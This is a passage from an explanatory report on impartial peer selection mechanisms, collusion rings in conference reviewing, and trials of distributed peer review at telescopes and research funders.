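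This is impartial because judges cannot win, except in that final lottery, and the organiser ignores candidates' nominations. But it wastes a lot of information. In the example, Anna wins 42 per cent of the time and Bo 32.5 per cent. In the remaining 26 per cent, the prize goes to someone nobody nominated, usually because Anna and Bo have both become judges.

### The permutation rule

Fischer and Klimm's permutation rule uses more of the nominations by letting people judge once they can no longer win:

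1. Put the contestants in a random order. The first is the provisional winner, with a count of zero.
2. Count the next contestant's nominations from people earlier in the order, leaving out any from the provisional winner.
3. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's, the newcomer takes over. Only then add the displaced person's nomination to the newcomer's count, if there is one.
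4. Repeat until the end of the order.

Suppose the order is Carla, Ellen, Anna, Bo, David. Carla starts with a count of zero, and Ellen replaces her, also with zero. Anna has a nomination from Carla, so she takes over with a count of one. Bo has nominations from Ellen and Anna, but at first only Ellen's counts. That matches Anna's count, so he takes over, and Anna's nomination then raises his count to two. David has none, so Bo wins. Anna could not have kept her place by withholding her nomination from Bo, because the organiser counted it only after Bo had replaced her.

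The table gives each contestant's chance of winning over all 120 possible orders, with the partition rule for comparison.

| Contestant | Nominations | Partition rule | Permutation rule | Permutation rule if Bo nominates Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 41.9% | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| Bo | 2 | 32.5% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Carla | 0 | 8.5% | 0% | 20.0% |
| David | 0 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ellen | 0 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |

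Bo's lie no longer helps him. It does move 20 percentage points from Anna to Carla, which matters if Carla is his friend.

Fischer and Klimm note the drawback that the organiser considers contestants one by one and so cannot process the nominations anonymously. This could worry people who fear retaliation.

### What impartial rules can and cannot guarantee

An impartial rule that doesn't use chance can give the prize to the contestant with the fewest nominations. Suppose Anna and Bo are the only contestants, they nominate each other, and the rule gives the prize to Anna. If Bo withdraws his nomination, impartiality requires that he still lose. If the prize must go to someone, Anna then wins with no nominations, even though Bo has one.

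Larger contests have a similar problem. Olckers and Walsh describe a theorem by Holzman and Moulin for contests in which everyone nominates one other person and there is a single winner. An impartial rule that doesn't use chance cannot guarantee both that a person nominated by everyone else will win and that a person nominated by no one will lose.

Lotteries help, but no impartial rule can guarantee more than half of the best possible result, measured by the winner's average number of nominations as a share of the highest number anyone received. Suppose Anna and Bo nominate each other and nobody else is nominated. At least one of them, say Anna, has no more than an even chance of winning. If she withdraws her nomination of Bo, her chance must stay the same, although she is now the only person with a nomination. The permutation rule reaches this limit of one half.

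The guarantees improve when people cannot abstain. The table includes later results that Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, summarise.

| Nominations each person makes | Rule | Guaranteed share | Upper limit for any impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | Partition | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Any number, including none | Permutation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
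| At least one | Permutation | 7/12 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one | Permutation | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one | Best known | 0.669 | 3/4 |

These are worst cases, which tend to have very few nominations. The partition rule's guarantee rises from 25 per cent when the leader has one nomination to 37.5 per cent with two and about 44 per cent with ten. In the example with five contestants, Anna has three nominations. The winner has on average 64 per cent as many under the partition rule and 87 per cent as many under the permutation rule. Another rule, by Bousquet and colleagues, comes close to 100 per cent when the leader has very many nominations.

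An outside prediction of the winner can also help. Cembrano and colleagues suggest putting the predicted winner last in the permutation order, so that more of that person's nominations count. When everyone makes exactly one nomination, a correct prediction guarantees the best result, and a wrong one still leaves a guarantee of one half. In the example, Anna would be certain to win if an expert had picked her, and would still win a third of the time if the expert had wrongly picked Bo. The prediction must not depend on the contestants' reports, or they could use it to influence their own chances.

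An organiser who is willing to withhold the prize can avoid lotteries by giving it only to someone with more than half of all the nominations. If everyone reports honestly, Anna wins with three of the five nominations. Bo cannot win by nominating Carla, but he can stop Anna from winning, and then nobody gets the prize.

### Exact Dollar Partition

Running a single-winner rule several times to award several prizes generally destroys impartiality, as Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) show in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*. A contestant can gain by helping a strong rival to win early and leave the competition.

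An ordinary partition rule for several prizes gives each group a fixed number of places, which works badly when most of the best people land in the same group. Exact Dollar Partition, which Aziz and colleagues devised, lets the assessments decide how many places each group gets:

1. Divide the contestants into groups of nearly equal size. Each person assesses only people in other groups.
2. Scale each person's scores so that they add up to one point.
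3. Give each group a share of the places equal to its share of all the points.
4. Round the shares to whole numbers by lottery, so that each group gets its exact share on average.
5. Select the highest scorers in each group.

In one of the paper's examples, eight people in four pairs compete for five places. The pairs' shares are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55, so each pair gets one place and a lottery decides which pair gets the fifth. The last pair has about a 55 per cent chance of getting it.

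Contestants cannot increase their own group's share, because each gives exactly one point to the other groups whatever they report. They cannot affect the order within their group either. The lottery is essential because, as Aziz and colleagues prove, no fixed way of rounding the shares can be impartial and always fill exactly the planned number of places.

Suppose eighteen people in three groups of six compete for six places, and the assessments favour four people in the first group and two in the second. A fixed quota of two places per group would leave out two of these six people and select two weak candidates from the third group. Exact Dollar Partition selects all six. However, one outstanding person in a weak group can attract so many points that the group also gets places for weaker members.

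### PeerNomination

*PEERNOMINATION* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) lets the number of winners vary, so it doesn't need to divide contestants into groups. Each contestant ranks a few others, and the organiser treats the top part of each ranking as nominations. A contestant wins if at least half of their assessors nominate them.

Suppose 130 people compete for 30 prizes and each ranks nine others. Each person has a quota of 30/130 of nine, or about 2.08 nominations, so the top two in each ranking get a nomination and the third gets one with 8 per cent probability. A person needs five nominations out of a possible nine to win. With accurate rankings, this produces slightly more than 27 winners on average, so Mattei and colleagues raise the quota by 0.13 to bring the average to about 30.

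The rule is impartial because it considers each contestant separately. If Bo marks Anna down, she may lose a prize, but that doesn't free a place for Bo. The organiser must fix the quota in advance, because if they raised it whenever there were too few winners, Bo could benefit from Anna's loss.

The number of winners can be far from the target when people disagree. In an example with three contestants and one intended prize, each contestant is first in one ranking and has a two-thirds chance of winning. The organiser would award no prize in 1 case out of 27 and three prizes in 8 out of 27.

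### How often the rules pick the best candidates

Aziz and colleagues compared several rules in simulations based on a trial by the US National Science Foundation in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. They simulated 130 proposals with a true order of quality, and reviewers who each ranked a few of them with random errors. Exact Dollar Partition selected between 0.5 and 5 per cent more of the top proposals than ordinary partitioning. Its results also varied less, and in the worst cases it did up to 25 per cent better.

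With 30 places, Exact Dollar Partition selected about one more proposal from outside the top group, on average, than adding up the scores did. Another impartial rule, Credible Subset, did about as well as adding up the scores when it selected anyone. It starts with the usual winners, adds everyone who could have joined them by changing their report, and draws the final list from this larger group. To stay impartial, it must sometimes select nobody, which can happen up to 23 per cent of the time with 30 places and nine reviews each.

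Mattei and colleagues ran similar simulations with 120 contestants. PeerNomination selected more of the best contestants than Exact Dollar Partition in most settings, and with nine reviews each it did almost as well as simply adding up the scores. Exact Dollar Partition did better when contestants reviewed only five others. PeerNomination tended to select slightly too many contestants, usually less than one extra, but it kept an overall advantage when the researchers made both rules select the same number.

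The simulated reviewers made mistakes but never lied, so the results measure how much an organiser loses by using an impartial rule when everyone is honest. With 30 prizes, the loss is small. The simulations did not test how much the organiser gains when contestants would otherwise mark down their rivals, which is the reason for using such a rule.

The simulated reviewers also did not differ in expertise. In real contests, the best judge of a proposal may be in the same group as its author. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) studies the resulting loss of expertise and develops ways to assign reviewers that preserve as much of it as possible. The loss is probably worst in small specialist fields, where few people can judge any given proposal.

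### Why honesty still needs a motive

Under an impartial rule, neither lying nor telling the truth changes the reporter's chance of winning, so the rule does not guarantee accurate reports. Under the permutation rule, for example, Bo's chance is 38.3 per cent whether he nominates the best candidate, the worst candidate or one chosen at random. If he cares only about winning, he has no reason to prefer any of these nominations.

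Fischer and Klimm think it reasonable to assume that people will nominate whoever they believe deserves the prize if their nomination can't affect their own chances. Many people probably would, but students in the envelope experiment still rated their rivals' quality too low when their ratings affected nobody's pay. An impartial rule would not remove that bias.

Under an impartial rule, contestants also don't hurt their own chances by ranking the entries without reading them. If few people read them, the results can be very poor. If all 130 contestants in the PeerNomination example ranked the others at random, the nominations would be so spread out that hardly anyone would collect five, and the organiser would award only about six of the 30 prizes. Exact Dollar Partition would award all 30, but largely by chance.

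Careful and honest reviewers can also share a bias. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming peer review, points out that applicants who review one another may still favour safe work over risky work under an impartial rule.

### Friends and enemies

An impartial rule protects only against people who lie to help themselves. If Bo wants Carla to win whenever he doesn't, he still gains from the lie in the earlier example, because it raises her chance from zero to 20 per cent without lowering his own.

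*Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) models an organiser who wants to give one grant to a needy person. The contestants all know who is needy, but the organiser does not. Any two contestants are friends, enemies or neutral towards each other. Contestants care first about their own chance of winning, and then want friends to win and enemies to lose, whether or not those people are needy. To keep reports honest, a rule must therefore stop contestants from using them to help themselves or their friends, or to harm their enemies.

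The organiser can stop reports from affecting the reporters' own chances if the organiser knows who is neutral towards whom, and every two contestants have at least one neutral person in common. The organiser ignores what friends and enemies report about each other, and excludes anyone whom a neutral person reports as not needy. If the reports are honest, needy people have equal chances and nobody else can win. Under stricter conditions, similar rules can use only enemies' reports or only friends' reports.

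If the organiser does not know the relationships and there are four or more contestants, no rule can make honesty everyone's best choice and always select a needy person when there is one. The proof compares two situations with four contestants:

- Only Anna is needy, and she and Bo are enemies.
- Only David is needy, and he and Carla are enemies.

Everyone else is neutral. If everyone reports honestly in the first situation, Anna is certain to win. If she switches to the report she would give in the second situation, she must still win, or she would have a reason to lie in the second situation. If Bo then switches his report in the same way, Anna must still win, or Bo could have harmed her, his enemy, by lying in the first situation.

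When everyone reports honestly in the second situation, David is certain to win. If we then replace David's and Carla's reports with those they would give in the first situation, David must still win, by the same reasoning. But both sets of changes end with the same four reports, and Anna and David cannot both be certain to win the only grant.

Bloch and colleagues suggest two rules for organisers who don't know the relationships. Under the first, a randomly chosen contestant picks the winner from among their friends, or from among other people if they have none. Under the second, two contestants are chosen at random and the rest vote between them. Both rules remove the reason to lie, but the winner may not be needy.

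Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of being needy. If everyone has three friends, the random chooser has at least one needy friend to select about 66 per cent of the time. The vote between two people selects a needy person at most 51 per cent of the time. But if everyone has exactly one friend, the random chooser always picks that friend, who has a 30 per cent chance of being needy, the same as someone picked by lottery.

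The positive results depend on everyone knowing exactly who is needy. If one neutral person makes an honest mistake, it could exclude someone who deserved the grant. Neighbours in Amravati rarely all agreed about who would gain most from a grant, so a rule that excludes people after a single negative report would work badly there.

When the organiser knows who is close to whom, putting friends and relatives in the same group under Exact Dollar Partition is more practical. Members of a group cannot affect one another's chances, and Aziz and colleagues show that they cannot gain by coordinating their reports with each other. But this needs many more people than the small groups in Amravati had.

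### Adding a payment for truthfulness

Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial selection, which removes the selfish reason to lie, with peer prediction, whose payments add a reason to be honest. They leave the combination's exact properties for further research.

If lying cannot improve a contestant's chances, then in theory even a tiny payment is enough to keep them honest, provided they care only about money and winning. In the earlier example with the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, Bo would lose about 15 cents by lying if each point paid one dollar. Paying all five contestants to assess four rivals each would then cost about 31 dollars, instead of over 1,000.

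Getting people to read the entries costs much more. In the same example, an honest reader averages 1.54 points, while someone who reports "good" without reading, and predicts that half of the others will also report "good", averages 1.43. If reading an entry takes 2 dollars' worth of effort, the organiser must offer about 19 dollars a point to make reading worthwhile, and each honest report then costs about 29 dollars. An impartial rule does not reduce this cost.

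The combination also requires the payment to be money or something else separate from the prize, because extra points towards the reporter's own application would let reports affect the reporter's chances again. Several people must assess each entry, so the groups in a partition rule cannot be too small. The payment must also outweigh any wish to help a friend, and it is still vulnerable to everyone giving the same answer.

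### Trials with real contestants

There is very little evidence about how people behave under impartial rules. Olckers and Walsh list 16 empirical studies of contests in which the assessors could also win. They pair only one with an impartial rule, and it is a laboratory study, not a field experiment. In that study, *HirePeer* (Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues), 320 online workers each made 50 comparisons between pairs of one another's job applications, and an impartial ranking algorithm combined their assessments. An earlier paper, *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* (Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, 2018), developed rules of this kind that produce a full ranking without letting people influence their own position in it.

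In the laboratory art contest by Balietti and colleagues, participants did not mark down direct competitors in the version with an unlimited number of equal prizes. This is indirect evidence that removing the gain from lying can stop people from underrating their rivals. It is weaker evidence that the permutation rule or Exact Dollar Partition would do the same, because these are harder to understand and require contestants to trust that their reports cannot hurt them.

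People already use one impartial rule outside the laboratory, on Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly. A tool there lets team members decide how much credit each deserves for a joint project. Olckers and Walsh found no research on whether the tool prevents manipulation. A direct test would randomly assign similar groups to an impartial rule or to simple totals and have independent judges assess the winners.

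## Side payments, traded favours and collusion

Under an impartial rule, Bo cannot help himself by lying, but he and Carla can each gain if they lie for one another. Groups of authors at computer science conferences have traded favourable reviews in this way, though nobody knows how common it is. There seems to be no randomised test of what happens when people can buy a peer's assessment. The main defence is to make it unlikely that partners will assess each other's work.

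### Bribes, trades and gratitude

A side payment is money or a favour that one participant gives another in return for a report, whereas a truthfulness payment comes from the organiser.

Bo could bribe Carla to praise his entry. They could also trade favours by agreeing to praise each other's entries, which leaves no payment for an investigator to trace. Reciprocity doesn't need an agreement, though. Carla may learn that Bo gave her a high mark and feel kindly towards his entry, and an organiser would find that much harder to ban than a bribe or a trade.

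### How a trade gets around the other remedies

In the earlier example of the permutation rule, Bo, Carla and David nominate Anna, while Anna and Ellen nominate Bo. Suppose Bo and Carla agree to nominate each other instead.

| Who switches | Anna's chance | Bo's chance | Carla's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.7% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Only Bo | 41.7% | 38.3% | 20.0% |
| Only Carla | 38.3% | 61.7% | 0% |
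| Both | 18.3% | 61.7% | 20.0% |

Neither of them gains by switching alone, as impartiality requires. But each raises the other's chances, and Anna pays for it.

Bo could also offer Carla money for her nomination. If the prize is $100, her nomination is worth about $23 to him on average. Switching her nomination to Bo doesn't affect her own chances, so even a small bribe leaves her better off unless she dislikes lying or fears being caught.

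Olckers and Walsh point out that partition rules do not stop people in different groups from trading favours. They also cite a proof by Alon and colleagues that, when people nominate one another for a fixed number of prizes, no rule can both resist manipulation by people acting together and perform well.

Peer prediction can pay people to collude, because reporters who all give the same answer score higher than honest ones. In the earlier example, at 34 dollars a point, Bo, Carla and David would each earn about 16 dollars extra by agreeing to call Anna's entry "bad".

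Side deals are harder to enforce when nominations are secret. If Bo pays Carla for her nomination, she can take the money and still nominate Anna without Bo finding out. Public nominations may shame some liars, but they also let anyone who pays for a nomination check that they received it.

### Reciprocity in the Johns Hopkins game

In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, Leek, Taub and Pineda (2011) measured reciprocity among 50 members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University. For 40 minutes, players could either answer multiple-choice questions or review answers that the software sent them at random. The two players with the most accepted answers won 5 dollars each, so reviewing took time away from answering questions that could help a player win.

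Reviewers were anonymous in three of the laboratories. In the other three, players saw who had accepted or rejected each of their answers, and a screen showed how many answers each player had accepted.

When reviews were open, each answer a player accepted raised the chance of acceptance for that player's own next answer by 2 per cent. Accepting an answer had no detectable effect when reviews were anonymous. Leek and colleagues called a pair cooperative if each player accepted the other's answers more often than they accepted answers in general. Such pairs made up 22 per cent of possible pairs under open review and 9 per cent under anonymous review.

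This suggests that people repay favours when they know who did them, but the evidence is thin. There were only three laboratories of each kind, and the researchers do not report assigning open reviews at random. Players could also talk during the game, so they may have arranged some of the reciprocity aloud.

Cooperative pairs judged answers 11 per cent more accurately than others, which the researchers take as a benefit of cooperation. A simpler explanation is that acceptances were correct more often than rejections across the whole game (78 per cent compared with 61 per cent), so pairs who accepted more of each other's answers would tend to look more accurate even if cooperation had not improved their judgement. Overall accuracy was about the same under open and anonymous review.

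### Reviewing rings at computer science conferences

Large computer science conferences recruit many of their authors as reviewers and ask them to bid for the papers they would like to review. In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described how a collusion ring exploited this system at an artificial intelligence conference. Members told one another the titles of their anonymous papers, hid their conflicts of interest, bid for each other's papers and wrote very positive reviews. Some sent threatening emails to reviewers outside the ring.

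Littman did not name the conference and relied on an investigation that its organisers had not published. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'plot promotions using conference collusion rings'*, three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such practices. Littman also told the magazine that people had alleged similar corruption in the review of US government grants.

More recently, strangers have begun to look for trading partners in public. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes posts on social platforms that offer to exchange bids and high scores at named conferences. The posts show that people want to trade, but not how many trades take place.

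It is puzzling that strangers would trust each other to trade favourable reviews. Once Bo has Carla's paper, praising it takes effort and risks punishment, while whether his own paper is accepted depends on what she writes. He does better to review honestly whatever she does. Carla can work this out too, so in Xing and Brian's model two strangers who will deal only once never trade.

They can trade if they expect to meet again, because authors see the reviews of their own papers and can drop a partner who cheats. In the model, cooperation lasts if

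δ ≥ (*s* + *e*)/*b* + *c*/(*pb*)

Here δ is how much the partners value the next round, allowing for the chance that there won't be one. A favourable review is worth *b* to the paper's author. Its writer spends effort *e* and faces expected punishment *s*. Using up a bid on the partner's paper means a loss of *c*, and the bid succeeds with probability *p*.

Suppose a favourable review is worth 100 dollars, and the costs are 40 dollars for effort, 10 for expected punishment and 5 for the bid. If two-thirds of bids succeed, δ must be at least 0.58. If a language model drafts the review and cuts the cost of effort to 8 dollars, δ only needs to be at least 0.26.

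In Xing and Brian's simulation of a conference with 6,000 papers, a two-person deal raised each partner's chance of acceptance from 25.0 to 28.2 per cent. When 5 per cent of reviewers used the most effective strategy, they displaced 70 papers by honest authors. The average quality of accepted papers barely changed, because the replacements were almost as good, so organisers who monitored only average quality would miss the collusion.

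These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, because conferences do not release the bids and assignments needed to measure the real effect.

A leak in November 2025 showed how much anonymity matters. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2025) reported that someone had exploited a software bug to collect the names of authors and reviewers for over ten thousand of its papers, and had circulated them online. ICLR immediately began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, which left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores.

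### Bribes for aid and credit

When a community decides who gets aid, a claimant can gain by paying a neighbour to support their claim. Olckers and Walsh consider a rule that gives aid to anyone who claims to be poor and whose neighbour agrees. The rule is impartial, but a rich claimant can pay the neighbour to agree and keep the rest of the aid.

To prevent bribes between neighbours, Rai proposed in 2002 that each pair share a fixed budget, say 100 dollars. If both claim to be poor and neither objects, each gets 50. If they agree that only one is poor, that person gets all 100. A poor neighbour who vouches for a rich one loses 50 dollars, and the rich one gains only 50, so no bribe can benefit both. But two poor neighbours each get half as much as a poor person who lives next to a rich one. The rule also gives two rich neighbours a reason to vouch for each other.

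Olckers and Walsh list 16 empirical studies, none of which tests side payments. They write that little is known about where collusion is most likely or how to discourage it. One of the studies found that a local loan committee favoured people with social ties to its members. The favouritism could reflect bribes, affection or the members' better information about their friends.

Sharing the proceeds does not always hurt the organiser. If neighbours could reliably share the profits from a business grant, they would all gain by giving it to the owner who would use it best. This would not work for aid meant for the poorest person, or for a prize that people cannot divide, such as a publication.

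### Random assignment

A trade is worth little if the partners are unlikely to assess each other. Suppose 140 people each submit one proposal and read four of the other 139, chosen at random. The chance that Bo reads Carla's proposal is 4/139, or 2.9 per cent. The chance that each reads the other's is roughly the square of that, or 0.08 per cent.

Matching people by topic raises these odds because it shrinks the pool. The last column of the table gives the chance that a proposal from a ring of five reaches at least one of its author's four allies. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula, which for 140 people gives 1 − (135 × 134 × 133 × 132)/(139 × 138 × 137 × 136), or 11 per cent.

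| People in the pool | Bo reads Carla's proposal | Both read each other's | A ring member's proposal reaches an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2.9% | 0.08% | 11% |
| 40 | 10.3% | 1.1% | 36% |
| 20 | 21.1% | 4.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 19.8% | 96% |

In Li and colleagues' simulations, a top score from an ally changed the decision on about 31 per cent of the papers that received one. At that rate, Carla's help would win Bo a place less than 1 per cent of the time in the pool of 140 and about 6.5 per cent in a pool of 20. An organiser therefore has to weigh the benefit of expert readers against the risk of collusion, especially in small fields.

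Letting people bid for what they review removes most of the protection that a large pool offers against collusion. Li and colleagues simulated a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers. Under random assignment, collusion got 0.24 per cent of the ring's papers accepted. When 30 per cent of the members' bids for each other's papers succeeded, the figure was 71 per cent. Each paper had 19 allies bidding for it, so almost all of them reached at least one ally, and a larger pool would not have changed that.

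### Limits on pairs and bans on mutual review

Organisers who want to use bids or expertise can still limit the chance that any one person reviews any one paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for finding the best matches under such a limit. On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a limit of 50 per cent kept 90.8 per cent of the match quality possible without one. This limit is loose, because a reviewer who would otherwise be certain to get a partner's paper still gets it half the time.

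Limits also make it harder for partners to trust each other. In Xing and Brian's simulation, randomised assignment cut the success rate of the most effective bidding strategy from 67 to 31 per cent. This raises the chance that a partner who bids as promised will miss the paper twice in a row from 11 to 47 per cent, so two misses are much weaker evidence that the partner never bid. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the limit.

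Another defence is to forbid two people from reviewing each other's work. The AAAI artificial intelligence conference did this in 2021 (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*). The ban does not stop a cycle in which Bo reviews Carla, Carla reviews David and David reviews Bo. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) studies how to find assignments without such cycles.

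A ban on mutual review has a limited effect even on collusion between pairs. In the pool of 20, Bo reads Carla's proposal 21 per cent of the time, and she also reads his in only about a fifth of those cases. The ban doesn't affect the other cases, and Carla can repay him in a later round. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the ban reduced the success rate of simple two-person deals only from 31 to 26 per cent.

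Organisers can also reduce the effect of each favour by dropping the highest and lowest score for every paper. In Li and colleagues' simulations with pools of 50, this removed 31 per cent of a ring's advantage. With four readers per paper, though, it discards half of the scores, including honest ones.

### Audits

Bids alone are poor evidence of collusion, because honest specialists also bid for one another's papers. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues added ten colluders to realistic bidding data and had them bid for all of each other's papers. The group that the best detection method identified overlapped with the real ring by only 31 per cent on average. In one dataset, colluders could be assigned up to 30 per cent of each other's papers to review without any of the methods detecting them.

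An auditor can instead check whether a group's reviews helped its own papers get accepted. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove a suspected group's reviews and recalculate which papers the conference would accept. The group looks suspicious if many more of its own papers are rejected than when the auditor removes the reviews of random groups of the same size. Rabinovitz and colleagues tested the method on collusion they had added to the data, since nobody has a reliable list of real colluders.

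Honest researchers who share an unusual approach might also fail this test, because they may sincerely rate each other's papers higher than outsiders do, whereas a random group of reviewers has no such shared taste. Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate a group, but it is too weak to justify punishing anyone without other evidence, such as messages arranging a trade.

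## Applicants who review one another's proposals

Some research funders and observatories ask everyone who submits a proposal to review several of their rivals' proposals, a practice called distributed peer review. In trials, it has roughly halved the time applicants wait for a decision. Evaluators have seen little sign of widespread gaming, but they could detect only crude attempts with the data they had.

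### Rewarding agreement with the consensus

The astronomer Michael Merrifield once had three weeks to assess 113 applications for the European Southern Observatory (ESO). Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed sharing such work among the applicants:

1. Each applicant receives *m* proposals from the same subfield and ranks them in the order they think the community would, whatever their own preferences.
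2. The organiser gives *m* − 1 points to the top proposal in each ranking, *m* − 2 to the next and so on down to 0, then adds up the points to make an overall list.
3. The organiser compares each applicant's ranking with the order of the same proposals on the overall list. Applicants who came close move up a few places, and those who were far off move down.

Anyone who misses the deadline for the ranking is out of the contest. To measure how close a ranking came, Merrifield and Saari suggest

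*Q* = 1 − *D*/(½*m*²)

where *D* adds up how many places each proposal is from its position in the consensus order, and ½*m*² is rounded down to a whole number. A perfect match scores 1 and a reversed ranking scores 0. For a contest with 100 applicants, they suggest promoting people who score above 0.6 and demoting people who score below 0.3, by up to ten places.

The table applies these thresholds to an applicant who ranks eight proposals. In the second and third rows, the rest of the ranking follows the consensus.

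| What the applicant does | *D* | *Q* | Effect on their own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the consensus | 0 | 1.00 | Moves up |
| Puts a rival last instead of third | 10 | 0.69 | Moves up |
| Puts the favourite last instead of first | 14 | 0.56 | None |
| Ranks at random | 21 on average | 0.34 on average | Moves down 37% of the time |
| Reverses the consensus | 32 | 0.00 | Moves down |

Suppose one applicant knows that another team already did the favourite's proposed research in 1982, and so ranks that proposal last. That applicant loses the promotion, while someone who moves a good rival from third place to last keeps it. In practice the saboteur would have less room to lower a rival's rank, because even honest rankings differ from the consensus. But the rule rewards agreement whether or not the consensus is right. Merrifield and Saari admit that it gives reviewers no way to present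 a decisive objection, and suggest that experts check the winning proposals.

Merrifield and Saari also worry that their rule could lead to "conservative mediocrity", since nobody wants to be alone in backing a long shot. They propose telling all applicants to support exciting, speculative work, but this helps only if applicants expect the others to comply. Peer prediction has a similar weakness, but its participants are at least asked for their own opinion, whereas applicants under Merrifield and Saari's rule are asked to forecast how others will rank the proposals. An applicant who does as asked may therefore rank a proposal higher than they think it deserves.

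The rule is not impartial, because applicants can change their own place through the rankings they submit, both by moving rivals and by earning a promotion. In a contest with 100 applicants, putting a rival last instead of third takes 5 of a possible 56 points from that rival, who drops about nine places. The applicant gains only one place from this, and only if the rival was just ahead. A promotion can move the applicant up ten places. In a large contest, predicting the consensus therefore helps an applicant more than harming a rival does, although the second row of the table shows that an applicant can sometimes do both.

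Unlike an impartial rule, this one gives applicants a selfish reason to read the proposals. In Merrifield and Saari's simulation, *Q* also separated competent reviewers from those who ranked at random and those who were malicious. However, the malicious reviewers reversed their whole ranking. A real cheat would more likely move one or two close rivals, which is much harder to spot.

The US National Science Foundation adopted the rule for a pilot in its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme. Fischer and Klimm say the pilot's lack of impartiality was deliberate. They think it debatable whether the rule gives reviewers the right incentives, and say it would be very hard to prove anything about those incentives without impartiality.

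### Telescope time

The Gemini Observatory tried distributed review in 2014, with volunteers who had already applied for telescope time through Canada. So few took part that each reviewed all the other volunteers' proposals. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the volunteers' ranking and the regular committee's grades, including agreement about the weakest proposals. The trial did not include the proposals that the committee rated highest, so it could not show whether rivals would have marked them down.

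ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, adopted the method on a much larger scale in 2021. *Solar Observing with the Atacama Large Millimeter-Submillimeter Array* (2022) explains that applicants must review ten proposals for each one they submit. A committee still judges requests for more than 50 hours on the main array.

Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, studied the first round, in which over 1,000 reviewers ranked 1,497 proposals. About 90 per cent of the assignments matched the reviewer's expertise. Applicants found 73 per cent of the comments helpful, and rated comments from students about as highly as those from senior researchers. These results counter the worry that applicants lack the knowledge to judge one another, but they don't show that the rankings were honest, because a reviewer can write a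 helpful comment and still rank the proposal too low.

### The Volkswagen Foundation trial

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tested applicants' reviews alongside a conventional panel on the same 140 proposals. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the trial. The call, Open Up, invited unusual projects in the humanities and social sciences, and applicants submitted short, anonymous proposals. The 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals, for a total of 1,387 reviews, about ten per proposal. They gave each proposal an overall score out of nine, a score on each criterion and a written comment. The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme scores.

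Stafford (2025), one of the evaluators, gave details of the workload in a talk that October.

| | Applicants | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 323 | 8, plus foundation staff |
| Hours of work | 1,763 | 279 |
| Time taken | About 6 weeks | 13 to 14 weeks |
| Proposals recommended | 10 | 11 |

Distributed review was faster than the panel because many people worked at once, although it took six times as many hours in total. With the extra hours, at least 70 per cent of proposals received more attention than a panel could have given them.

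The two methods agreed on three proposals, and the foundation funded all 18 that either had recommended. Two independent lotteries would have had 0.8 proposals in common on average, and three or more about 3 per cent of the time, so the overlap is probably not just luck, though it is small. The methods agreed more at earlier stages. The panel shortlisted half of the 140 proposals and 42 reached its final discussion. Nine of the applicants' ten choices made the shortlist and eight reached the discussion, according to Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025), an article by the evaluators.

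Low overlap does not mean the applicants lied or the panel was right. In interviews, participants said the applicants had judged the ideas, while the panel had judged the quality of the proposals. Panels can also follow a persuasive member.

Chance affected the applicants' choices too. The evaluators drew 500 new samples from the reviews to see how the results might have differed with other reviewers. On average, only 5.49 of the ten winners won again. No proposal won every time, and 74 per cent of all proposals won at least once. When they split the reviews into two sets, only 34 per cent of the proposals in one set's top quarter were also in the other's, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. In ESO's earlier experiment with distributed review, the figure was 33 per cent.

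The evaluators give conflicting figures for why scores vary. Stafford's slides attribute 19 per cent of the variation to differences between proposals and 9 per cent to differences between reviewers, some of whom mark more harshly than others. The abstract of *Applicants as reviewers* gives roughly the reverse, with 9 per cent for proposals and 20 per cent for reviewers. Either way, about 70 per cent of the variation has other sources, mainly disagreement between reviewers about a particular proposal.

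A British trial fits the slides' figure of 19 per cent better than the abstract's 9 per cent. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) reports that agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal to 0.7 with nine. The standard formula for averaging scores predicts 0.41 and 0.68 if differences between proposals account for 19 per cent of the variation, but only 0.23 and 0.47 if they account for 9 per cent. The trial was a different call, though, so this doesn't settle which figure is correct for Germany.

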